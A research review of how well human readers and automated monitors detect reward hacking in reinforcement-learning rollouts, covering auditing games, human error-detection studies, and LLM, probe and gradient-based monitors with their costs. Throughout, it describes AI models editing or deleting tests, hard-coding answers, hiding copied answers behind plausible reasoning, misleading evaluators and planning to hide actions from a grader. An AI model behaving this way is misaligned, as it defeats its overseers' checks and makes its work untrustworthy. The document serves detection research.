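| 1 | Weights and data | Inspected the model's internal activity | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Catalogued odd behaviour, then inspected internal activity | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Got the model to reveal clues, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Never found the objective | Over 70 |

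The first two teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that researchers can interpret by looking at the text that activates them. One researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and checked which patterns became active. One of these patterns led the team to the synthetic documents after 90 minutes of work. Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its strange habits, such as ending an unrelated answer with a film recommendation. It then combined these examples into a prompt and found a pattern related to errors in reward models.

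Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's supposedly private notes and let the model continue them. Some continuations mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study about their errors, which gave the team terms to search for. At about the same time, a team member also found the documents by searching the pretraining text for two fictional names from a reinforcement learning rollout, one of which appeared in a synthetic document. This worked because the models that wrote both texts tended to reuse certain names, so Marks and colleagues don't expect the trick to help in a real audit.

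Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the model's reward-seeking behaviours. Without training data, it could not rule out simpler explanations, such as developers having directly trained each odd habit into the model.

### How much the game says about discovery

The auditors had to discover something that nobody had described to them, unlike the five readers in the CHERRL study. But all three successful teams relied on documents that openly discussed the objective, which Marks and colleagues acknowledge may have made the game unrealistically easy for the teams with data. There may be no such document when a policy finds an exploit by itself during reinforcement learning.

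The documents were also easier to find than their rarity suggests. They made up one in 10,000 sequences, so a person reading at random would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. In a later test, the researchers searched the data for text similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and a synthetic document came 20th in the results. A person could have read the first 20 results in an afternoon, but would first have had to think of a suitable search. Searches for direct examples of the exploits, such as a recipe with needless chocolate, usually failed.

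The game provides little evidence about reading high-scoring rollouts. No team worked out the objective from those rollouts alone, and the only clue documented as coming from one of them was the coincidence of names. Team 4 lacked the rollouts, but it also lacked the weights and the synthetic documents, so comparing it with the other teams doesn't show how much the rollouts helped. The teams also differed in size and experience, and four teams are too few for a reliable comparison.

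The game was harder in one respect than an ordinary review of rollouts, because the auditors had to explain why the model behaved as it did. Some noticed one exploit, the model's habit of adding irrelevant facts such as the atomic numbers of elements, but didn't understand it and spent time searching the facts for encoded messages. During training, noticing the habit might be enough, since a developer could then check whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers with atomic numbers.

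A better test of manual review would give people high-scoring rollouts from several runs, some with a planted exploit and some without, and not tell them what the exploit was. The runs without an exploit matter because odd behaviour is often harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a similar game about models that hide their abilities, and in the first phase the auditors wrongly accused all three.

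*AuditBench* (2026) extends the auditing game to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, so that researchers can compare tools for finding these behaviours. The investigator is an AI agent, not a person. The paper reports that even when a tool produces accurate hypotheses about the hidden behaviour, the agent may not use them effectively.

People can have the same trouble with hints. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports user studies in which some patterns that seemed helpful turned out to be counterproductive when people used them. The paper did describe an exploit that nobody had planted. The reward gave agents 0.02 for each message they sent in certain phases, and sparse autoencoders revealed that the agents were sending duplicate messages. The habit had also spread to similar actions that earned nothing.

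## Experiments on how well people spot errors

A reader can sample a rollout that contains an exploit and still miss it. The earlier sample sizes are based on readers recognising either all exploits or 70% of them. Experiments with human reviewers give some idea of the real rate, although most asked people to find mistakes in answers, code or images rather than reward hacking.

### Wrong answers that people approved

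Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve wrong outputs. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates human judgement. They compared outputs from before and after this training on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

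For the first task, the team hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, and gave them three minutes per question, with access to the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements, and neither group knew which version of the model had produced an output.

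The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the share of wrong outputs that people approved. Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but for someone searching for errors it is the share of errors missed.

| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Model trained on human judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
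| Questions | Model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became more convincing but hardly more correct. With the first reward model, people's verdicts on the questions were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since people spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

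In the programming experiment, the team rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's wrong attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% and was easier to catch. The trained model's programs were also harder to follow, which led people to rely more on their tests. A reader who checks rollouts much as the scorer does will tend to miss the same exploits.

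### A dispute about the training

Other researchers later examined the study's code and concluded that faults in the training setup may have caused much of the effect. For the question task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to answer. The reward models received the question, the answers and the argument but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the researchers repeated this training, the resulting models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

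They then gave the full passages to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer policy model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed close to 50%.

This failure to reproduce the result doesn't show that the missing text was the only cause. When the researchers removed the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy was lower, but it did not fall during training as the reward rose. The different model or the added reasoning must therefore have mattered too. The researchers did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the task-specific reward model. On the programming task, they found that about 30% of problem descriptions exceeded the length limit, but they did not test how much this affected the results.

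The original team replied that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. The team had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people with too little time to check a long article. It stands by its claim that the model learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, but now also describes the experiment as a model organism, an artificial case built for study. The paper's description of the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline no longer looks fair.

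The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Its measurements of human readers still hold, because people approved wrong outputs regardless of any faults in the training. Even before the model went through RLHF, people missed 30% of its wrong programs and over 40% of its wrong answers, and afterward they missed 48% of its wrong programs.

Those figures suggest a detection rate between 52% and 70% for programs. The time limit is realistic, since Auriel's estimate comes to nine minutes per rollout. But a reader of training rollouts can also see the policy's reasoning, its tool calls and the scoring code, and looks for signs of cheating as well as wrong results. The detection rate could be higher for a blatant exploit and lower for one that leaves the output looking normal.

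### Code review with more time

People also miss errors when they have much longer than ten minutes. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors at OpenAI to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to check that an LLM critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data then reviewed the altered code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

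These reviewers caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people made fewer comments. The second reason they give is missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and the third is that some bugs were hard to find. The comparison somewhat understates what people can do, since the team says that some individuals could surely have beaten the models. But the programs were short and none involved several files, so errors in a long agent rollout could be harder to spot.

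The team also gave some reviewers CriticGPT's comments to edit. These reviewers wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. When contractors compared critiques of naturally occurring bugs, they preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones about 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% that would indicate no difference. These bugs were also relatively easy to spot, because a person had already caught each one.

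Another test used answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The first contractors had therefore missed real problems, but the difference between the two figures overstates how much the critiques helped, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, and those were probably worse to begin with.

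Critiques did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult competition problems. Contractors saw two programs, one correct and one incorrect, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running either. The team had drawn many samples from the model to find correct solutions to these problems, and the critics could not spot the bugs in the incorrect programs.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that critiques may not be enough for extremely complex tasks, even when the reviewer is an expert, and that CriticGPT looked for errors in one place, while real mistakes can be spread across an answer. OpenAI has since built a code reviewer that can explore a whole repository and run programs, and it describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment. The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence of how much current models can help, but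 they are still useful as a measurement of how well people spot errors unaided.

### People who read agent transcripts

More recent studies have people read transcripts of AI agents, which are closer to training rollouts. These studies usually aim to check an automated judge, so they measure how often the person and the judge agree. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) had people grade a sample of transcripts for violations, then treated their grades as correct when scoring automated scanners. If the people overlooked a violation, a scanner's correct detection of it would be marked as an error.

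Human checks of automatic labels can be lenient. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one author reviewed 90 agent traces with the automatic labels in view, and for 67 of them confirmed every label in a single step. The human and automatic labels agreed 100% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but this means little because all 67 human labels on that question came from the single-step confirmations. On whether the agent had genuinely verified its work, the human label was "no" for 75 of 81 traces, so someone who answered "no" every time would have matched 93% of the human labels. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.29 on this question. Similarly, if nearly all rollouts are clean, a reader who never reports an exploit will agree with almost every label.

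*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which an annotator reviewed 30 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. In one disagreement, the annotator treated minor file edits as unimportant, although the rubric counted any editing, creating or deleting of files while answering. The team attributed this to human misinterpretation. The annotator may well have seen the edits and dismissed them, so some misses come from how a person understands the instructions, and reading the transcripts more carefully would not prevent them.

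Experts also disagree about what counts as a serious error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with PhD-level training in statistics reviewed 40 data analyses, three reviewers per analysis, without knowing that AI agents had written them. Their agreement averaged 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI reviewer matched the majority verdict on 28 of the 40 analyses.

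The agents had analysed the same data under different personas and reached opposing conclusions, yet human and AI reviewers found no major methodological errors in most of the analyses. An agent could apparently reach a desired result by choosing among defensible methods, and an expert who read only the finished analysis would have nothing to object to. If training rewarded one conclusion, a reader would have to compare many rollouts to notice the pattern.

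None of these studies planted exploits in long transcripts and counted how many of the exploits people found, so the detection rate for the material that training reviewers read is still unknown.

### When exploits are rare

Most rollouts a reader sees will be clean, and people tend to miss things they rarely find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task, in which people looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

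*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects showed no reliable change. People may also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner.

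Caruso and colleagues found that professional experience made no significant difference. The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital, where about 1% of screening cases showed cancer at the time. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

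The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers, so the two conditions differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that the higher stakes in the clinic should have made radiologists more careful there, which would have narrowed the gap. They could not have run a cleaner experiment, because clinicians would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

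The effect may be even larger for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied an airport-scanner game where players searched for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This matters for reward hacking because an individual exploit can be very rare even if cheating as a whole is fairly common.

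Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses among radiologists or novices, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so the average effect may be smaller than the published experiments suggest.

We have good reason to expect something similar when people read rollouts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image, unlike the brief signals in older studies of attention, stays in view until the expert moves on. A rollout also stays in view until its reader moves on. After forty clean rollouts, a reader might skim the next one or accept an innocent explanation for a strange command.

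But people in these experiments searched images, usually for targets that someone had described to them. Reading code or an argument takes different skills, and a reader of rollouts may not know what the exploit looks like. The effect was also larger in studies that told people after each image whether they had been right, and readers of rollouts seldom find out what they missed. In some classification experiments without feedback, people did the opposite. As clear cases became rarer, they stretched the category to include more borderline ones. A reader who rarely sees a real exploit might therefore start to flag harmless oddities.

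If the miss rates from 2005 did apply, readers would have to read noticeably more rollouts, but still a manageable number. Suppose an exploit appears in 1% of high-scoring rollouts. A reader who misses 7% of exploits needs about 320 independent reads for a 95% chance of catching it at least once, and one who misses 30% needs about 430. Sampling high-scoring rollouts would then also make readers less likely to dismiss exploits, because they would come across them more often.

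Researchers have had little success in reducing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of seven attempts, which included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was showing people a short burst of images with many targets and giving feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms. In rollout review, a false alarm usually just means someone has to check the rollout again, so a team could reasonably try having reviewers warm up on rollouts with known exploits. Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps.

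### What a reader needs in order to see an exploit

Detection rates for one kind of exploit may not apply to another, because people need different things to recognise different exploits.

Some exploits are visible in the text. For example, anyone who reads the code in the median task and knows what it does can see the early exit. The five readers in the CHERRL experiment agreed closely about exploits of this kind, but they had a description of each one. Readers are most likely to miss such exploits through inattention or, if the effect of rarity carries over to text, because the exploits are rare.

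Running code can reveal exploits that are hard to see by reading it, but the choice of tests matters. Wen and colleagues describe tangled programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote, because the evaluators wrote too few tests and the wrong kind. Reviewers need tests that differ from the ones used to compute the reward, including tests with unusual inputs and large numbers.

A domain expert may immediately see an error that other readers miss. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so it would also open files in "/safedir-private". If the tests never try such a folder, the code gets full reward even though the restriction doesn't work. A reader without a security background could study the line for a long time and still find it sensible.

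Readers can miss even an obvious exploit in a long transcript. In HackBench's doctored research logs, the cheat is typically one command among hundreds. Someone who read that command alone might recognise it immediately, but few people will read every command that closely. Length mostly makes it harder to find the first example, since a text search can then find others.

Finally, the evidence may be absent from the text, as in the Mythos Preview rollout where the model's internal activity, but not its written reasoning, suggested a plan to hide actions from the grader. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives a rough idea of how well people do when the text isn't enough to judge by. Ten volunteers read 29 pairs of AI sessions and tried to tell real compliance with instructions from false or partial compliance. Their agreement was barely above chance (κ = 0.130), and the majority correctly identified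 none of the 15 compliant responses. The study was small and the task deliberately difficult, so the exact figures are weak evidence. But if two rollouts have the same text and only one involves cheating, no reader can tell them apart, and a developer would need other evidence, such as complete system logs or measurements of the model's internal activity.

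## Measured accuracy and cost of automated monitors

An automated monitor can examine every rollout in a training run, so it won't miss an exploit just because nobody sampled the rollout containing it. But it can fail to recognise the exploit, as a person can, and even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms over a million rollouts. Researchers have measured both kinds of error for several designs, from simple rules to classifiers that use the policy's internal activity.

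### Fixed rules and hidden tests

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as a log search for code that ends the process early. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, but it finds only exploits that somebody has already thought of.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared rule-based checks for reward hacking with LLM judges in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with a test script and test cases that the agent could edit. One check flagged any change to these files. Another ran the finished program on hidden test cases and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

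Both checks misclassified some attempts. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script in six cases, which triggered the first rule, but its solution was correct each time. The team thinks Gemini had learned to clean up test files it had created itself. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed the hidden tests with a shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Claude Code also hard-coded answers to a few visible tests and then failed others, so a monitor that checked only passing programs would have missed those attempts.

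An LLM judge that read the problem and the final program did better. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no exploit that the team knows of. However, the set contained only 12 examples of reward hacking, and people mainly reviewed programs that one of the checks had flagged. Apart from some spot checks, the team assumed the rest were honest, so an exploit that got past every check would not count as a miss.

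### A language model that reads each rollout

An LLM judge that reads the whole rollout is the closest substitute for a human reader. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) converted eleven public datasets to a common format for testing such monitors. They tested six models on 5,021 open-ended units from six of the datasets. Each unit is a task with one response, which may be a short text or a long series of tool calls. The models received the same instructions and rated the probability of reward hacking in each response from 0 to 100, with a score of 50 or more counted as a flag.

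The main measure is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate across all flagging thresholds. Like the AUC in EleutherAI's study, it is the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean response, so guessing gives 0.5.

The best AUROC pooled over all six datasets was 0.962. Pooling can inflate a monitor's score, because the monitor gets credit for ranking an obvious hack from one dataset above an obviously clean response from another. The team therefore also averaged the AUROCs from the separate datasets.

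| Monitor | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC per dataset | False-positive rate | Detection rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets only) | 0.960 | 0.938 | 9.4% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% | 86% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% | 79% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% | 85% |

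The last column is estimated from each monitor's accuracy, its false-positive rate and the share of hacks in the test set (about 51%). By this estimate, the better monitors catch around nine in ten hacks. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study caught only 52–70% of wrong programs, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. For example, in four of the six datasets, a model had written the hacks on request, which may make them easier to recognise than exploits from real training.

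GPT-5 Nano caught about as many hacks as Llama 4 Maverick but flagged more than five times as many clean responses. Its scores for clean responses were spread over the whole range, so a threshold of 50 worked poorly for it. Most of the models tested were small and cheap, and a developer would probably use a stronger one on its own training runs, so the results may understate what is now possible.

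Monitors were less accurate on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from the evaluation organisation METR, and TRACE, a set of coding sessions. These are the two datasets of multi-turn tool use, and they most resemble agent training. For the four strongest models with results on all six datasets, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on these two than on the other four. Qwen 3.5 Flash, for example, dropped from 96.1% to 80.2%.

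Much of the difference came from missed hacks, as these four models' detection rates were 24.7 to 28.4 points lower on tool-use transcripts. That implies Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite detected roughly two thirds of the hacks in those transcripts. GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, was 9.4 points more accurate on them.

The datasets also differ in length, task, type of exploit and labelling method, so Quan and colleagues don't attribute the drop to tool use alone. They excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 units, all from MALT and more than a quarter of that dataset. The figures leave out the longest sessions, which may be the hardest to judge.

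Stronger models also have trouble with long sessions. Li and colleagues asked monitors to identify the cheating commands in HackBench, the set of research logs with inserted cheats. This is a stricter test than flagging a whole rollout, because a monitor loses points if it notices the cheating but picks the wrong command. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and is high only if both are high. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100, followed by Muse Wonder with 61.47.

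Monitors can do even worse if they see only the transcript. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a model that received the task, the transcript and the outcome, but no system records or information on how the reward came about. It was right in 36.4% of trials, missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. The paper concludes that a transcript alone contains too little information, but this can't fully explain the result, because guessing would be about 50% accurate on a balanced sample. Something in these transcripts apparently made the hacks look more legitimate than the honest work.

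### Summaries, excerpts and extra training

Developers can shorten long rollouts before a monitor judges them, as Anthropic does with summaries. Quan and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which one model copies out the most suspicious passages and a judge sees only those, on 800 units. When Qwen 3.5 Flash did both jobs, its AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.958. When GPT-5 Nano chose the passages and Qwen judged them, AUROC fell to 0.879, because a strong judge can't make up for evidence that a weak model leaves out.

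Hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge also affected accuracy, but not consistently. It lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC to 0.950 but raised that of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849 on a larger set. Both did much worse when shown only the reasoning and none of the actions (0.645 and 0.655).

Another option is to train a small model specifically to detect reward hacking. The team trained Qwen3.5-4B this way, leaving out one dataset each time and testing on it, which is a reasonable test of how well a monitor works on unfamiliar material. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. It improved on five of the six datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the sixth, School of Reward Hacks.

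A monitor trained on multiple-choice questions scored almost perfectly on new questions of that kind (0.999) but no better than chance on open-ended responses (0.492). A trained monitor's high score on data similar to its training data is therefore weak evidence that it will catch a new exploit.

### Comparing several rollouts at once

The agent in the CHERRL experiments did well partly because it could compare outputs from different stages of training. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested comparison directly by having monitors judge coding sessions either one at a time or in groups of up to ten. They used their TRACE dataset of 517 sessions, 268 of which have exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

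GPT-5.2, the best monitor, scored 45% on single sessions and 63% on grouped sessions. These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for exploits and the F1 for clean sessions, although the paper calls them the "Detection Rate". A monitor that never raised a false alarm could score 45% on this dataset while catching only about one exploit in eight.

When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed very many exploits. Its score rose by 34 points when it judged sessions in groups of ten, the largest gain of any model. Across all the monitors, most of the improvement in naming the type of exploit came from increasing the group size from one session to five.

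The monitors also named exploits more accurately when 90% of the sessions in a group were clean than when 25% were. Comparison may therefore work best early in training, while most attempts at a task are still clean. Once nearly every attempt uses the exploit, the developer would need to add rollouts from an earlier checkpoint to have enough clean attempts for comparison.

Monitors sometimes detected an exploit but labelled the session clean because the simulated user had accepted the result or the agent had openly described its shortcut. They also classified deliberately poor solutions as ordinary engineering flaws. They were better at detecting mechanical exploits, such as changed tests, than exploits that depended on context, such as leaked information or misuse of a tool.

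### Measuring how much reasoning the answer needed

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, also called TRACE, based on the idea that an exploit usually takes less effort than the task. The method doesn't judge the text of a rollout, which may look honest even when the policy cheats. In one of the paper's environments, each mathematics problem has a problem ID that is secretly the correct answer, and a policy can copy the ID and still write a plausible derivation.

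The method cuts off the policy's reasoning at several points, such as 10% or 50% of the way through, and forces it to answer immediately. For mathematics, the team samples five answers at each point and plots their average proxy reward against the share of the reasoning kept. The score is the area under that curve, which is different from AUROC.

A policy that could give a rewarded answer from the start would score close to 1, and one that needed the first 90% of its reasoning would score about 0.1. The method flags a response if its score is above the average for the policy before training.

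In one comparison on mathematics problems, the effort score reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, the effort score reached 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning stayed below 0.1. The researchers identified hacks by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one and checking whether the policy then failed. This gives more reliable labels than human judgement, but it works only because they knew where the loophole was.

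Wang, Joshi and colleagues also used the scores to find a loophole without telling the monitor about it. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished them, a comparison a person could also make. The model identified the leaked problem IDs. It didn't find the leak when they grouped the responses by the verdicts of the monitor that read the reasoning.

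The method can't assess a policy that writes no reasoning, which happened with one small model in the programming experiments. A policy that guesses the answer to a multiple-choice question early can score high without any exploit, and so will one that overthinks easy problems. The assumption that exploits take less effort than honest work may also fail for agents. Breaking into another system to find an answer key can take many steps, so an effort score might not distinguish it from honest work.

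### Classifiers on internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to distinguish one kind of behaviour from another. It can run while the model is still writing, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao trained two versions of each of three small models, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. They used sparse autoencoders to break down the models' activations and trained linear classifiers to tell the versions apart.

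They then tested the classifiers on models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. F1 ranged from 0.760 to 0.946, with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers treated as correct. Catching a hack that GPT-4o had missed would therefore lower a classifier's F1.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 173,561 coding rollouts from Qwen3-8B. Its most accurate monitor combines activations with simple features of the final code and tests. The monitor's AUROC was 0.997, calculated by comparing exploits with clean attempts at the same problem and averaging over problems. The monitor added 8 milliseconds of delay and used no extra tokens.

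In environments where the policy could edit the tests, 98.2% of exploits changed them, so comparing the test file before and after each rollout would also find nearly all of these exploits, along with any harmless edits.

The team also found that a monitor trained to recognise only successful exploits was poor at recognising attempts in general. In the environments with editable tests, its AUROC for attempts was between 0.133 and 0.650, while monitors trained on all attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998. A value below 0.5 means the monitor tended to rate attempts as less suspicious than honest work, because its training data labelled failed attempts as clean. A developer who looked for exploits only among high-scoring rollouts and labelled everything else clean would train a monitor with the same weakness.

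A small arithmetic experiment gives a reason to doubt that probes are always worth the effort. A researcher trained a half-billion-parameter model on sums that included subtractions, using a grader that also accepted the total you get by ignoring the minus signs. The model never learned to exploit this, so the researcher made the problems harder, printed the wrong total in the prompt and showed an example of copying it. The model then learned to copy the number in about five steps.

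A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998. Checking whether the answer matched the printed number detected every case without access to the model's internals. When the researcher changed the grader to require several lines of working, the policy solved the sums honestly and never learned to fake the working.

This experiment used one tiny model, with a single run for each setting. The policies in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* did learn to hide copied answers behind plausible reasoning. Even there, a developer who suspected the problem IDs could have checked them against the answers. Probes are therefore most useful when no easy check exists or nobody has thought of the right one.

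A monitor can also use gradients, which show how a model's weights would have to change to make a response more likely. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compresses each response's gradients from five layers of the model into a short list of numbers, then uses these lists to sort the responses into two clusters. A person reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

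On logic questions, this method had an F1 of around 80%, compared with about 60% for the effort score and 40% for a model that read the reasoning. On programming tasks, the figures were about 80%, 60% and 10%. The method's F1 fell once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering favours groups of similar size. For the same reason, it would probably also perform worse when only one rollout in 2,000 contains an exploit.

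The method combines an automated measure with a small amount of reading by a human expert, but language models took the expert's place in the experiments. The method is meant for hacks that look honest in the text, yet the expert has to recognise them from that text. Reading 16 similar examples together may help, but nobody has shown that people can recognise the hacks this way.

A monitor that is accurate on a fixed set of rollouts may also become less accurate if developers use it to penalise the policy. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that accuracy before training poorly predicted how well a monitor worked as a penalty. Jiang and colleagues report that their monitor remained accurate when used this way, so the outcome seems to depend on the monitor and the environment.

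### How labels can hide shared mistakes

When people label the test rollouts, the exploits they miss distort a monitor's measured accuracy. Suppose 1,000 rollouts contain 100 exploits and human reviewers recognise 70 of them. A monitor that flags only those 70 gets a perfect score, although it has missed 30. A monitor that flags all 100 appears to have raised 30 false alarms.

The TRACE dataset can't show how monitors handle exploits that people overlook, because it contains only sessions that people could recognise and classify. Its engineers accepted about 81% of the sessions they reviewed, and the team dropped the rest. Rejections were more common for subjective kinds of exploit. Deshpande and colleagues report that people performed well on the dataset, but the team's selection partly explains that result.

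People verified the labels for only 936 of the 5,021 units in the *RH-Detect* tests.

| Source of verification | Datasets | Units |
|---|---|---|
| People | MALT, TRACE | 936 |
| LLM judge | School of Reward Hacks, Matonski prompts | 2,146 |
| Fixed rule | Countdown-Code | 334 |
| None | Jozdien realistic reward hacks | 1,605 |

The strongest monitors did worst on the two datasets with human verification. This may be because long tool-use sessions are harder to monitor, or because LLM monitors agree more often with labels from another LLM than with labels from people. These tests can't separate the two explanations.

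For *HACKTRACE*, GPT-5.4 labelled most of the rollouts and a rule labelled the rest. Human auditors agreed with 97.0% of the labels on 305 test rollouts, but they had help from a language model, so this is weaker evidence than a fully independent reading. Researchers can avoid these problems by swapping the hint in a prompt or planting an exploit that a program can recognise, but so far they have done this mostly with simple loopholes.

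### What a million rollouts would cost

Reading a million rollouts at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or around 80 years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, it would cost about $8.3 million. Ten minutes is close to Auriel's estimate of nine, but neither figure comes from a timed study, and long agent sessions could take much longer.

A language model would have to process 20 billion tokens if each rollout had 20,000. The cost of this input is:

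cost = 20,000 × price per million tokens

Prices vary widely between models and change often. The monitor would cost $5,000 with a small model at an assumed $0.25 per million tokens, and $100,000 with a large one at an assumed $5. Reading by people would cost about 1,700 times as much as the small model and 80 times as much as the large one.

The model's written verdicts add to the cost. At 500 tokens per rollout, they total half a billion tokens, and providers usually charge more per token for output than for input. A monitor that reasons at length before each verdict could cost several times more.

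Comparing rollouts in groups doesn't have to add much to the cost of monitoring, because the monitor can read each rollout once as part of a group. But ten rollouts of 20,000 tokens each fill a 200,000-token context window. This limit kept Deshpande and colleagues from testing larger groups.

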